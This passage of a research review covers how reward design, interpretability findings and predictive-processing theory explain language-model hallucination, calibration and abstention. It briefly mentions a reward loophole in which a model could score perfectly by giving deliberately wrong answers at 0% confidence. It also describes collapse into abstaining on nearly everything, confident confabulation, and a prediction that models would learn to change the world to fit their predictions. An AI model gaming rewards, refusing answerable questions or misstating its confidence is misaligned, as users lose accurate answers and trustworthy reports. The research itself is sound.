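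The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right, which earns *p*² on average. Since *p*² grows with *p*, it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the model were rewarded only for calibration, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being correct would receive −0.24 on average, while a deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence would receive 0. The model could then score perfectly by giving only wrong answers and reporting 0% confidence in each. Damani and colleagues also show that the logarithmic score, another standard measure that rewards honest probabilities, can't replace the squared gap. With that change, the honest answer at 60% would receive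 about −0.07 on average, and the absurd answer would again score higher.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six benchmarks it hadn't trained on, including SimpleQA and two mathematics benchmarks.

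| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: ECE | Other tests: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

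The calibration reward nearly removed the calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by about one point. The figures for the right-or-wrong reward are what one would expect from a model that gives 100% confidence for every answer. If 63% of its answers were right, such a model would have a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A second model trained only to judge confidence did nearly as well on calibration as the calibration reward, but it was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on the unfamiliar tests, and this approach requires running two models.

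Most of the improvement came from the calibration reward rather than from asking the model to write about its uncertainty before it stated its confidence. When Damani and colleagues gave the same instructions to the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip that written analysis.

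### Paying for abstention

The calibration reward doesn't teach a model to abstain, because even an answer with an accurate confidence of 10% earns 0.01 on average. The model therefore answers and leaves the user to decide whether 10% is good enough. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) instead gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A model that maximises this reward answers only when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). The paper suggests λ = 1 for homework help, which sets the threshold at 50%, and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, which sets it at 99%.

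*TruthRL* (2025) found that a right-or-wrong reward, which gives no penalty for wrong answers, quickly drove abstention almost to zero. A three-way reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer preserved it. The training method in these experiments, GRPO, samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one response abstains and another is wrong, the right-or-wrong reward gives both 0, so the model learns nothing from the difference, while the three-way reward scores the abstention higher.

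According to *KARL* (2026), a fixed reward that ranks correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above wrong answers can discourage guessing so strongly that a model abstains on nearly everything early in training. Many questions are too hard for the model at that stage, so its responses to them are all either wrong or abstentions, and the abstentions always earn more. Once every response in a group is an abstention, the rewards are all equal and give no signal for changing the model's behavior.

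Later methods try to keep the balance by adjusting the reward for abstaining. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that changing this reward directly controls the tradeoff between accuracy and false answers. For agents that search the web, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes a different reward for each question. The method first estimates how often the agent answers a question correctly when it can't abstain, then gives a larger reward for refusing questions the agent usually gets wrong. It also adjusts the reward during training if the agent starts to refuse too often or too rarely.

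### Training one model to follow any threshold

All these methods train a particular tolerance for risk into the model, so a hospital and a quiz app might need different versions. A model that followed a confidence threshold given in the prompt would avoid the need for separate versions, but the first attempt to train one failed. Wu, Liu and colleagues (*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) gave a model a random threshold with each mathematics problem and scored it by the formula for confidence targets. The model's refusal rate barely changed with the threshold, and it refused too often even at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. They concluded that varying the threshold made the training signal too noisy.

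*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the way GRPO normalizes rewards can cancel the effect of a heavier penalty for wrong answers. GRPO usually subtracts a group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one of four responses abstains and the other three are wrong. The rewards are 0, −1, −1 and −1 at a confidence threshold of 0.5, and 0, −9, −9 and −9 at 0.9. After the division, both groups give the same training signal, +1.73 for the abstention and −0.58 for each error. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve the difference between the penalties, and the paper found that such groups are rare.

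They removed the division. Large penalties could then dominate training, so they gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, without changing the point at which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and HotpotQA and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model responds to the threshold, but 81% is short of the 90% specified in the prompt.

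### Objections and replies

A model that often says "I don't know" may be reliable but useless. The collapse reported in *KARL* and the refusals that Wu and colleagues saw show that training with abstention rewards carries this risk, but it can be avoided. The models that He and colleagues trained kept nearly all their ability to answer, and used it when the prompt set the threshold to 0, which means answering every question. At that setting, the 4B model got 57.4% of all the questions right, against 58.2% for the same model trained with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. At 30B parameters, the figures were 64.1% and 64.0%.

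Another problem, as Kalai and colleagues concede, is that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. A company that builds a product on a model can set a threshold in its standing instructions, but a general assistant has none. The calibration reward can be used without a known threshold. Wu and colleagues consider a model that states its confidence and a user who accepts the answer only if that confidence reaches a threshold *t*. They rescale the reward for confidence targets so that a right answer scores 1, an error −1 and an abstention 2*t* − 1. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average reward for stating confidence *q* is 2*q* − *q*² when the answer is right and −*q*² when it is wrong, exactly as in the reward that Damani and colleagues use. So the calibration reward already prepares a model for users whose tolerance for error is unknown,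 provided that they look at the stated confidence. Users who ignore it would be better served by a model that abstains.

The most serious objection is that the model is less well calibrated on unfamiliar tasks. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, calibration error was 0.03 on the kind of question the model had trained on but 0.21 on the other tests. The second figure is less than half the error of the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, but still large. On unfamiliar tests, their model also gave contradictory answers to the same question, with confidence figures that added up to more than 100%.

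Wu and colleagues trained a 4B model to state its confidence, using only mathematics problems. Its calibration error on SimpleQA was then similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. This result is more hopeful, but it is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model that gets 5% of the questions right can be perfectly calibrated by stating 5% confidence every time, even if it cannot tell which of its answers are right.

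He and colleagues' results on a revised version of SimpleQA suggest that this difficulty is real. Across thresholds from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell short of the stated threshold by an average of 0.38 for their 4B model and 0.39 for the model with the ordinary reward, which had never learned to follow a threshold. Their model lost fewer points to wrong answers, which suggests that it abstained more often, but the answers it gave were hardly more likely to be right. He and colleagues think that most errors on such questions come from missing facts, which leaves the model few answerable questions to pick out.

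## What a model's internal states show about its knowledge and its confidence

Training can teach a model to abstain from questions it can't answer only if its computation differs between those questions and ones it can answer. Researchers look for this difference in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each of its layers computes for each token. They have found signals that separate known from unknown material fairly well, but the confidence models state in words often doesn't match these signals.

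### Early tests of self-evaluation

In an early test, described in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) studied models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They had each model answer a question, then showed it its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They used the probability that the model gave to "true" as a measure of its confidence. Without examples in the prompt, this probability was typically close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With twenty worked examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and the answers that the 52B model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. Showing the model five of its own attempts at a question also helped, presumably because disagreement among them is a sign of uncertainty.

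Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether a model can predict its success before it answers. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an extra output to predict, from the question alone, what share of them would be right. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions for the 52B model, with the four training tasks listed first.

| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
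|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story (LAMBADA) | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The predictions generalized to new kinds of questions but were often poorly calibrated. For example, when trained only on trivia, the extra output gave low scores to almost every LAMBADA item.

The experiment can't show that the signal existed before training, because training adjusted the whole model along with the extra output. The predictions might also reflect how hard a question is for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's, so at least part of what each learned was specific to that model.

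They also looked briefly at a model after preference training. It seemed badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. The training had apparently made the model's probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them.

### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

Later studies looked for signals that a model already has, without training it to report them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, patterns of activity they could link to a concept, such as a particular person. They traced how these features strengthen or suppress one another.

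This model declines to answer by default. Any question from a user activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards replying that it lacks the information. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "basketball". The model doesn't recognise the name Michael Batkin, so it declines to answer the same question about him. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

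The same mechanism can produce a confabulation without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper in his field that he did not write. His name had activated some of the "known entity" features, though more weakly than Jordan's did. These features suppressed the refusal even though the model had no paper of his to recall, and its knowledge of his field then made a famous title from that field a likely answer. When the researchers strongly suppressed the "known entity" features, the model declined to answer. It also declined, with no intervention, when asked for a paper by a less famous researcher.

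The signal thus depends on whether the name is familiar, even when the question is about one particular fact. That would explain why a model can decline to discuss someone unfamiliar but invent details about a minor celebrity. However, the evidence comes from a few short prompts, and Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on those. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their natural strength to change the answers, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

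In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated the result in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for features that were active almost exclusively on one of the two groups. The best features distinguished known from unknown entities across all four types. In Gemma 2 2B, one responds to the film title "12 Angry Men" and another to the invented "20 Angry Men".

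Ferrando and colleagues next asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature raised refusals to almost 100%, and removing it from the model's weights made refusals much less common. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. They had found these features in the base model, which was not trained to refuse, so chat training seems to have used a signal the model had already learned from predicting text.

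The "unknown" feature also affects recall. To retrieve a fact about someone, attention heads in later parts of the model copy information from the name's position to the position where the answer begins. These heads draw less on unfamiliar names than on familiar ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature weakened this copying even for familiar names.

In a further test, Ferrando and colleagues took questions that a chat version of Gemma 2B had answered instead of refusing, and examined its activations just before each answer began. One feature, which also responds to phrases such as "remains under investigation", separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. This model's activations therefore often indicate that it is about to give a wrong answer, but not reliably enough to catch every error.

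### How a stated confidence comes about

A warning sign inside the model helps users only if it affects what the model writes. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model works out its confidence while answering or only when asked for it. The experiments were mainly with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. In the prompt, a line break separates the answer from the later request for a confidence rating. A language model processes text in order, so its activations at the line break cannot depend on the request.

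Changing the activations at the line break nevertheless changed the rating. In one experiment, the researchers copied these activations from a question with a low rating to one with a high rating. The high rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two questions with high ratings had no comparable effect. The activations also explained much of the variation in ratings that token probabilities did not. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates its answer automatically and retrieves the result when someone asks for it. Gemma's ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so the evaluation contained some information about accuracy.

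A model's stated confidence can also leave out information that its activations contain. A probe is a simple classifier trained on those activations, here to predict whether an answer is right. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), probes reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance.

### Components that inflate stated confidence

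In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that make its stated confidence too high. They studied two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers took the scores the model gave to possible ratings just before it wrote one. They subtracted the average score for low numbers, such as 0 and 30, from the average for high numbers, such as 70 and 99, to measure how strongly the model leaned towards high confidence.

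Zhao and colleagues then took the questions that the model had got wrong and replaced its answer in the transcript with the correct one. In some cases this sharply lowered the leaning towards high confidence, so the leaning had been stronger for the model's wrong answer than for the correct one. For these cases, they estimated how much each connection in the model contributed to the change. Keeping only about 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, preserved at least 70% of the effect. Removing these connections eliminated 74–79% of the leaning. The most influential components were mainly in the middle and later layers, and most of them were the same on all three tests.

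The researchers altered the ten highest-ranked components in two ways while the model was writing its rating. Averaging replaces each component's output with a fixed average from transcripts that contain the correct answer. Steering subtracts part of the typical difference between a transcript with the wrong answer and one with the correct answer. The table gives the ECE and, for steering, uses the best result among the strengths they tried.

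| Model and test | Unaltered | Averaging | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

PopQA and NQOpen questions require short factual answers, while MMLU questions are multiple choice. In a test on the larger Qwen2.5-7B, steering cut the error on PopQA from 0.65 to 0.07.

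These results show that the ten components strongly affect the model's stated confidence, but not that steering them made stated confidence more useful for identifying wrong answers. For Llama on PopQA, increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The Brier score also reflects how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so the stronger setting probably made confidence in the two more alike. Ordinary statistical rescaling of stated confidence, which needs a set of graded answers, achieved an ECE of 0.008 on the same test. Zhao and colleagues present steering mainly as evidence about the mechanism, not as a better method of correction.

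They argue that these components are poorly connected to the computation that tracks facts. Part of their evidence comes from replacing the model's answers in the transcript. For example, Qwen had said that Henry Feilden was an architect, when he was a politician. Across many such questions, inserting the correct answer lowered the leaning towards high confidence by an average of 8.5 points. Inserting another plausible but wrong answer, such as "priest", lowered it by 7.7, and inserting an unrelated phrase, such as "board game", lowered it by 8.7. The model leaned more towards high confidence when its original answer was left in place, and whether the replacement was correct made little difference.

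The researchers used the same method to find the components that retrieve the answer. Only about three of the top ten were also among the top ten for confidence, and the connections that mattered for one task were almost unrelated to those that mattered for the other.

The way they selected cases weakens this argument. They searched only cases where the correct answer had lowered confidence, so they were unlikely to find components that respond properly to truth. When they searched cases where the correct answer had raised confidence, they found a different set of components, and none of the original top ten ranked near the top. The models therefore seem to have some components that favour correct answers and others that add confidence whether or not the answer is correct. This is compatible with the evaluation that Kumaran and colleagues found in a larger model. Zhao and colleagues suspect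 that reward training strengthens the bias, but they did not compare models before and after it.

### Injecting doubt into a model's reasoning

An agent working through a long problem needs to detect a mistake soon after making it. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, tested this ability in four open models. The largest, Phi-4, has 14.7 billion parameters, and the other three, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, have about half as many. The models made 15,200 attempts at mathematics problems. After each step, the model had to report its confidence in that step and in all the steps so far.

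Theron kept the problems that a model solved in 15–85% of its attempts, which were within its ability but not easy. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each failed solution, without access to the confidence figures. Theron checked 30 solutions by hand and agreed with Claude on the exact step in 28.

The models' stated confidence barely changed in response to the 2,017 errors. At the step containing the first mistake, their average confidence in their work so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Stated confidence fell by ten points or more in 8.7% of cases for Llama, in fewer than 2% for Qwen and Mistral, and never for Phi-4. Among steps at the same position in a solution, it separated sound steps from faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56. The step number alone gave an AUROC of about 0.7 across positions, because later steps are more likely to follow a mistake.

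Theron then cut off solutions right after the first error, replaced the model's confidence figures with 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. He did the same with solutions that were correct up to that point. The table shows how often the models reached the right final answer.

| Model | After an error: 95% | After an error: 10% | After correct work: 95% | After correct work: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
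| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

Every model corrected more errors after a low confidence figure. When also instructed to re-examine the work whenever confidence was below 50%, Qwen and Phi-4 recovered in about 38% of cases. But the models also reacted to low figures when their work was correct. Under the same instruction, Llama reconsidered 92% of its correct solutions after a low figure, and its success rate on them was 53%, compared with 76% after a high figure.

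An outside monitor that inserts doubt must therefore be accurate enough to do more good than harm. For Llama without the added instruction, doubt gains 10.2 points after an error and costs 13.0 points after correct work. If a share π of the monitor's warnings is right, the net gain is

10.2π − 13.0(1 − π)

which is positive only when π exceeds 56%. The corresponding thresholds are 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral. The figure for Phi-4 is uncertain, because only 25 problems were of suitable difficulty for it.

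Theron concludes that these models are limited more by how well they detect errors than by how well they respond to doubt. Their ability to repair errors is also limited, since no model recovered in more than about 40% of the cases where it gave a low confidence figure. The experiment doesn't show whether the models fail to register their mistakes at all or register them without changing the percentages they write. Comparing those percentages with token probabilities, or separately asking the models to check the finished steps, could help distinguish these explanations, but Theron did neither.

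### The case for reporting uncertainty faithfully

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose training models to report their uncertainty instead of expecting them to avoid every error. They argue that models have become more accurate on factual questions mainly by storing more facts, and have improved less at telling what they know from what they don't. In the studies they reviewed, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was usually between 0.70 and 0.85.

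In a simulation, a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71 would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would have to withhold about 28% of its correct answers, and that share would drop below 5% only at an AUROC of about 0.95.

Yona and colleagues propose that, instead of abstaining, a model should answer and express as much doubt as it has. They measure its uncertainty by how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. Suppose a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers. Abstaining on all of them avoids 40 errors but also withholds 60 correct answers. Hedging keeps the correct answers and warns the user that any of the 100 could be wrong. Yona and colleagues would reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states confidently. They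 consider it achievable for a model to express its doubt accurately, because it has to match its words only to its own internal state, not to the outside world.

Theron's results show how far small models are from this goal. He selected problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others, so its answers must often have conflicted, yet its stated confidence stayed near 100%. His injection experiment also suggests that reporting doubt accurately would help the model as it continues. But hedging every step equally would do harm, because doubt about correct steps makes models abandon them.

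The line-break experiments support the claim that a usable signal exists, at least in models of up to 27 billion parameters. The components that inflate confidence are an obstacle, but steering can reduce their effect with a fairly small change. Neither finding shows that training can make a model's words match its uncertainty on each answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports an attempt on Gemma 3 4B to turn the agreement among a model's answers into stated confidence. The preregistered version failed, and the method worked only after a later change, which is weaker evidence than a preregistered success.

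Yona and colleagues also point out that training examples that teach a model to say "I'm not sure" become outdated as its knowledge changes, and may then teach it to doubt facts it knows or to sound sure of facts it doesn't. They add that a model might learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a name is rare, instead of drawing on its own uncertainty. As the "known entity" features show, a model can be familiar with a name without knowing the fact in question, so this shortcut would be a poor substitute.

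Some researchers think that better probes could find a reliable signal of truth, which would let models abstain while withholding far fewer correct answers. Yona and colleagues doubt that such a signal exists for the whole range of rare facts, and note that truth probes often work poorly on new kinds of question. Even if a model reported its uncertainty perfectly faithfully, users would get no warning of a misconception that it repeats every time. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only better knowledge can remove them.

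Much of the detailed evidence comes from small open models. Zhao and colleagues used models with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, Ferrando and colleagues' largest had 9 billion, and Theron's had 14.7 billion. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial model, but it is several generations old. Theron left out models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer. According to Yona and colleagues, such models express their confidence considerably better than others, even though they may confabulate more. The near-total failure of self-monitoring that Theron found may therefore not extend to them.

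## The predictive-processing account of priors and evidence

Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper in his field, although nothing in the question pointed to that paper. People make similar mistakes. For example, someone waiting for a friend in a busy station may hear their own name in the noise because they expect to. Predictive processing, a theory of how the brain works, explains such mistakes by how much weight a person gives to expectations relative to the senses. Some researchers apply it to language models, treating training as the source of expectations and the prompt as the source of evidence.

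### Predictions, errors and precision

In predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will receive, and only the mismatch, called the prediction error, travels upward. The brain then revises its beliefs to reduce the error. As Ciria, Schillaci and colleagues (2021) explain in *Predictive Processing in Cognitive Robotics*, this reverses the traditional view of perception, in which the brain builds a picture of the world from signals that travel inward from the eyes and ears.

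The size of the revision depends on precision, the inverse of variance, which measures how reliable the brain takes a belief or signal to be. Suppose someone guesses the temperature of a room and then reads a thermometer. The guess is the prior, with mean μ₁ and precision π₁, and the reading is the evidence, with mean μ₂ and precision π₂. If both follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, Bayes' rule combines them into a new belief, the posterior:

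posterior mean = (π₁μ₁ + π₂μ₂) ÷ (π₁ + π₂)

Suppose the prior mean is 20 degrees and a thermometer reads 30. If the prior has a precision of 4 and the thermometer has a precision of 1, the posterior mean is (4 × 20 + 1 × 30) ÷ 5 = 22 degrees. If the precisions are swapped, it is 28 degrees. The prediction error is 10 degrees in both cases, but it moves the belief by 2 degrees in the first and 8 degrees in the second.

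The formula also shows how a badly weighted prior can cause overconfidence. The posterior mean depends only on the ratio of the two precisions, while the posterior precision is their sum. Suppose the correct precisions are 1 for the prior and 4 for the thermometer, which gives a mean of 28 with a precision of 5. Someone who gives the prior a precision of 16 arrives at a mean of 22 with a precision of 20, and is much too confident in a worse answer. Underrating the thermometer, with a precision of 0.25, also gives a mean of 22, but the posterior precision is only 1.25. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* describes both too much confidence in the expectation of a voice and too little weight on the silence that contradicts it as possible causes of hearing voices.

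The brain can reduce prediction error by changing a belief or by acting so that the senses receive what it predicted. Researchers call the second option active inference. On this account, someone who wants a cup predicts the feeling of holding it, and reaching for the cup removes the mismatch. Actions can also reduce uncertainty, as when someone checks a second thermometer.

### Conditioned hallucinations

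If overweighted priors cause hallucinations, people who hallucinate should be especially likely to hear a sound that they have learned to expect. Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017) tested this in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*. They recruited 59 people in four groups:

| | Hears voices daily | Doesn't hear voices |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed psychotic illness | 15 | 14 |
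| No diagnosis | 15 | 15 |

Because some voice-hearers were well and some patients heard no voices, the researchers could separate the effects of hallucinating from those of illness.

The researchers first measured how loud a tone had to be for each person to detect it in white noise. Participants then completed 360 trials, each with a checkerboard on a screen. Early on, a detectable tone usually accompanied the checkerboard, so participants learned to expect one. In later trials, the tone was more often very faint or absent. Participants reported whether they had heard it and showed their confidence by how long they held down the response button. Reporting a tone when none had played counted as a conditioned hallucination.

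All four groups had conditioned hallucinations. Voice-hearers, with or without a diagnosis, had more of them and were more confident in them. The groups differed only when the tone was absent or so faint that participants had a 25% chance of detecting it, which is when they had the least sensory evidence to weigh against their expectations. Brain scans showed that areas responsive to real tones were more active during conditioned hallucinations than when people correctly reported silence. This suggests that participants heard something and weren't just guessing.

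Powers and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of learning to each person's responses. One of its parameters, ν, is the weight of the prior relative to the sound, similar to the ratio π₁ ÷ π₂ in the temperature example. The two count equally at ν = 1, and the prior counts for more above 1. Voice-hearers had higher values of ν regardless of diagnosis, and higher values predicted more confidence in the conditioned hallucinations. The groups did not differ in how randomly they turned perceptions into responses. People with a psychotic illness, whether or not they heard voices, were slower to recognise that the link between checkerboard and tone was becoming unreliable.

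### Replications and disputes

Later work supports the main result but suggests a smaller effect in the general population. Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, ran a similar experiment online with 447 people, using pictures of spiders or flowers instead of a checkerboard. People more prone to hallucination-like experiences again reported hearing more tones that had not been played and gave more weight to their priors. But people one standard deviation higher in proneness were only about 0.13 standard deviations higher in prior weight. More anxious people gave their priors less weight.

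In a related task, people listen for speech in noise. *Hallucinations and auditory-verbal signal detection studies* (Medcalf-Bell, Moseley and Barkus, 2026) pooled 15 such studies with 1,391 participants. People who hallucinated, or were prone to, were more inclined to report a voice whether or not there was one, by about 0.56 standard deviations. The studies varied so much that a new one could plausibly find the opposite. This measure can't distinguish hearing a voice from being inclined to say yes, which is why the brain scans in the tone experiment matter.

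Some results go against the theory. *Investigating the lateralisation of experimentally induced auditory verbal hallucinations* found weak evidence that, among people conditioned to expect spoken words, those prone to hallucinations made fewer false reports. According to *Multisensory perceptual and causal inference is largely preserved in medicated post-acute individuals*, comparisons of people with schizophrenia and healthy people have found both too much and too little reliance on priors.

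Buck, Iigaya and Horga (2025) argue in *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* that the phrase "strong prior" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a person is slow to change an expectation when the evidence contradicts it. They simulated such observers in a signal-detection task, and slow learning alone produced neither a bias towards reporting the signal nor more confidence in false reports. Both effects appeared when the observers also began by expecting the signal too often. Slow learning preserves an expectation, so it does harm when the expectation is already wrong. Several other models also produced both effects, including one that learns more from the presence of a signal than from its absence, so existing data don't single out one mechanism.

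Another explanation of hallucinations is that priors are too weak. The brain normally predicts the sensory effects of its own inner speech and dampens them. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* describes the idea that when this prediction is too imprecise, inner speech is not dampened and seems to be someone else's voice. The mistake would then be about where a signal came from, which is also the central question in research on confabulation.

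### Mistaking imagination for observation

In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye used the term "reality monitoring" for deciding whether a memory comes from something perceived or something imagined. *The neural signature of reality-monitoring* summarises the theory that Johnson and others developed from this, in which memories carry no label that records their source, so people infer it from clues. Rich sensory detail suggests a real event, while traces of the mental effort of constructing a scene suggest imagination. If this inference fails, a person can sincerely report an imagined event as a memory.

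Discover Magazine describes a test of this idea by Turner, Cipolotti and Shallice (2010). Patients who confabulated heard 15 words and imagined 15 others from cues such as "a fruit beginning with A". They later did well at the task, except that they said they had heard many of the words they had only imagined.

*Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) argues that the brain has to distinguish imagination from reality because it uses the same system to imagine and to perceive. To work out whether a sofa will fit through a door, a person uses what they have learned about how objects look when they turn. Duplicating that knowledge in a separate imagination system would be wasteful, but with a shared system, the brain can't tell from the system's activity alone whether a sofa is really there. Imagined scenes are usually less vivid and more deliberate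 than perceived ones, but neither clue is fully reliable. For example, some mental images are involuntary, and people can deliberately direct their attention when they perceive.

Armin Schnider, a neurologist in Geneva, instead thinks that patients who act on confabulations have lost the ability to sense whether a memory refers to the present. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who was a patient in his clinic after a brain haemorrhage. She believed that she worked there and kept leaving therapy sessions to see her own patients. Such false ideas mostly come from real experiences, often old habits.

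Schnider tests this ability by showing people a long series of pictures and asking them to point out repeats. In a second run with the same pictures, they must report only those that have already appeared in that run. Every picture is now familiar, so familiarity no longer helps them identify repeats. Confabulating patients made many more false reports in the second run, while patients with equally poor memories who did not confabulate did as well as before. As patients recovered this ability, their confabulations stopped. Schnider distinguishes the process from Johnson's source monitoring, which is conscious and effortful. Brain recordings from healthy people suggest that his filter acts within 200 to 300 milliseconds, before a person recognises what the memory is about.

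Both accounts differ from the popular idea that confabulating patients fill gaps in memory. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* reports that such patients, when asked what they did on 13 March 1985, tend to answer "I don't know", as healthy people do. A language model that invents a birthday for an obscure chemist is therefore filling a gap in its knowledge, which these patients often don't do.

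### Language models as predictive systems

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) applies active inference to language models and compares their training to perception. The training text corresponds to sensory input, and training adjusts the model to reduce its prediction error, as a brain is thought to do. Because language reflects the world, a model that predicts text well should also learn a good deal about the world.

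Kulveit and colleagues compare a language model's training text to overheard conversations that switch every few minutes to another year, place and set of speakers. If someone hears that a woman drew her sword and shouted that heretics must die, the next words could come from a history, a fantasy novel or a video game. A listener who had only ever heard such fragments would have no reason to treat current events as more real than fiction. Kulveit and colleagues therefore consider some hallucinations an expected result of this training.

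They liken the way a model rereads its own output to delusion of control, a psychiatric symptom in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences. It also resembles a failure of reality monitoring, because text the model invented and text it received arrive in the same form. They suggest presenting training documents in a more orderly way, with a stable context, and helping the model distinguish its own text from the user's, but they tested neither remedy.

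Kulveit and colleagues see the loop between action and perception as the largest difference between models and living things. An animal sees the results of a movement at once. A model's output also affects the world, for instance when people publish it or follow its advice, but the effects reach the model's parameters only if they appear in the text used to train a later version, perhaps a year afterwards. The researchers expected developers to tighten the loop, for example by training on conversations with users or by updating models continuously. They predicted that models would then become more like agents and learn to change the world to match their predictions.

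Today's agents have part of this loop, since they often receive the results of their tool calls within seconds. But those results normally don't change the model's parameters, so an agent can use what it has learned only while the results, or notes about them, remain in the context.

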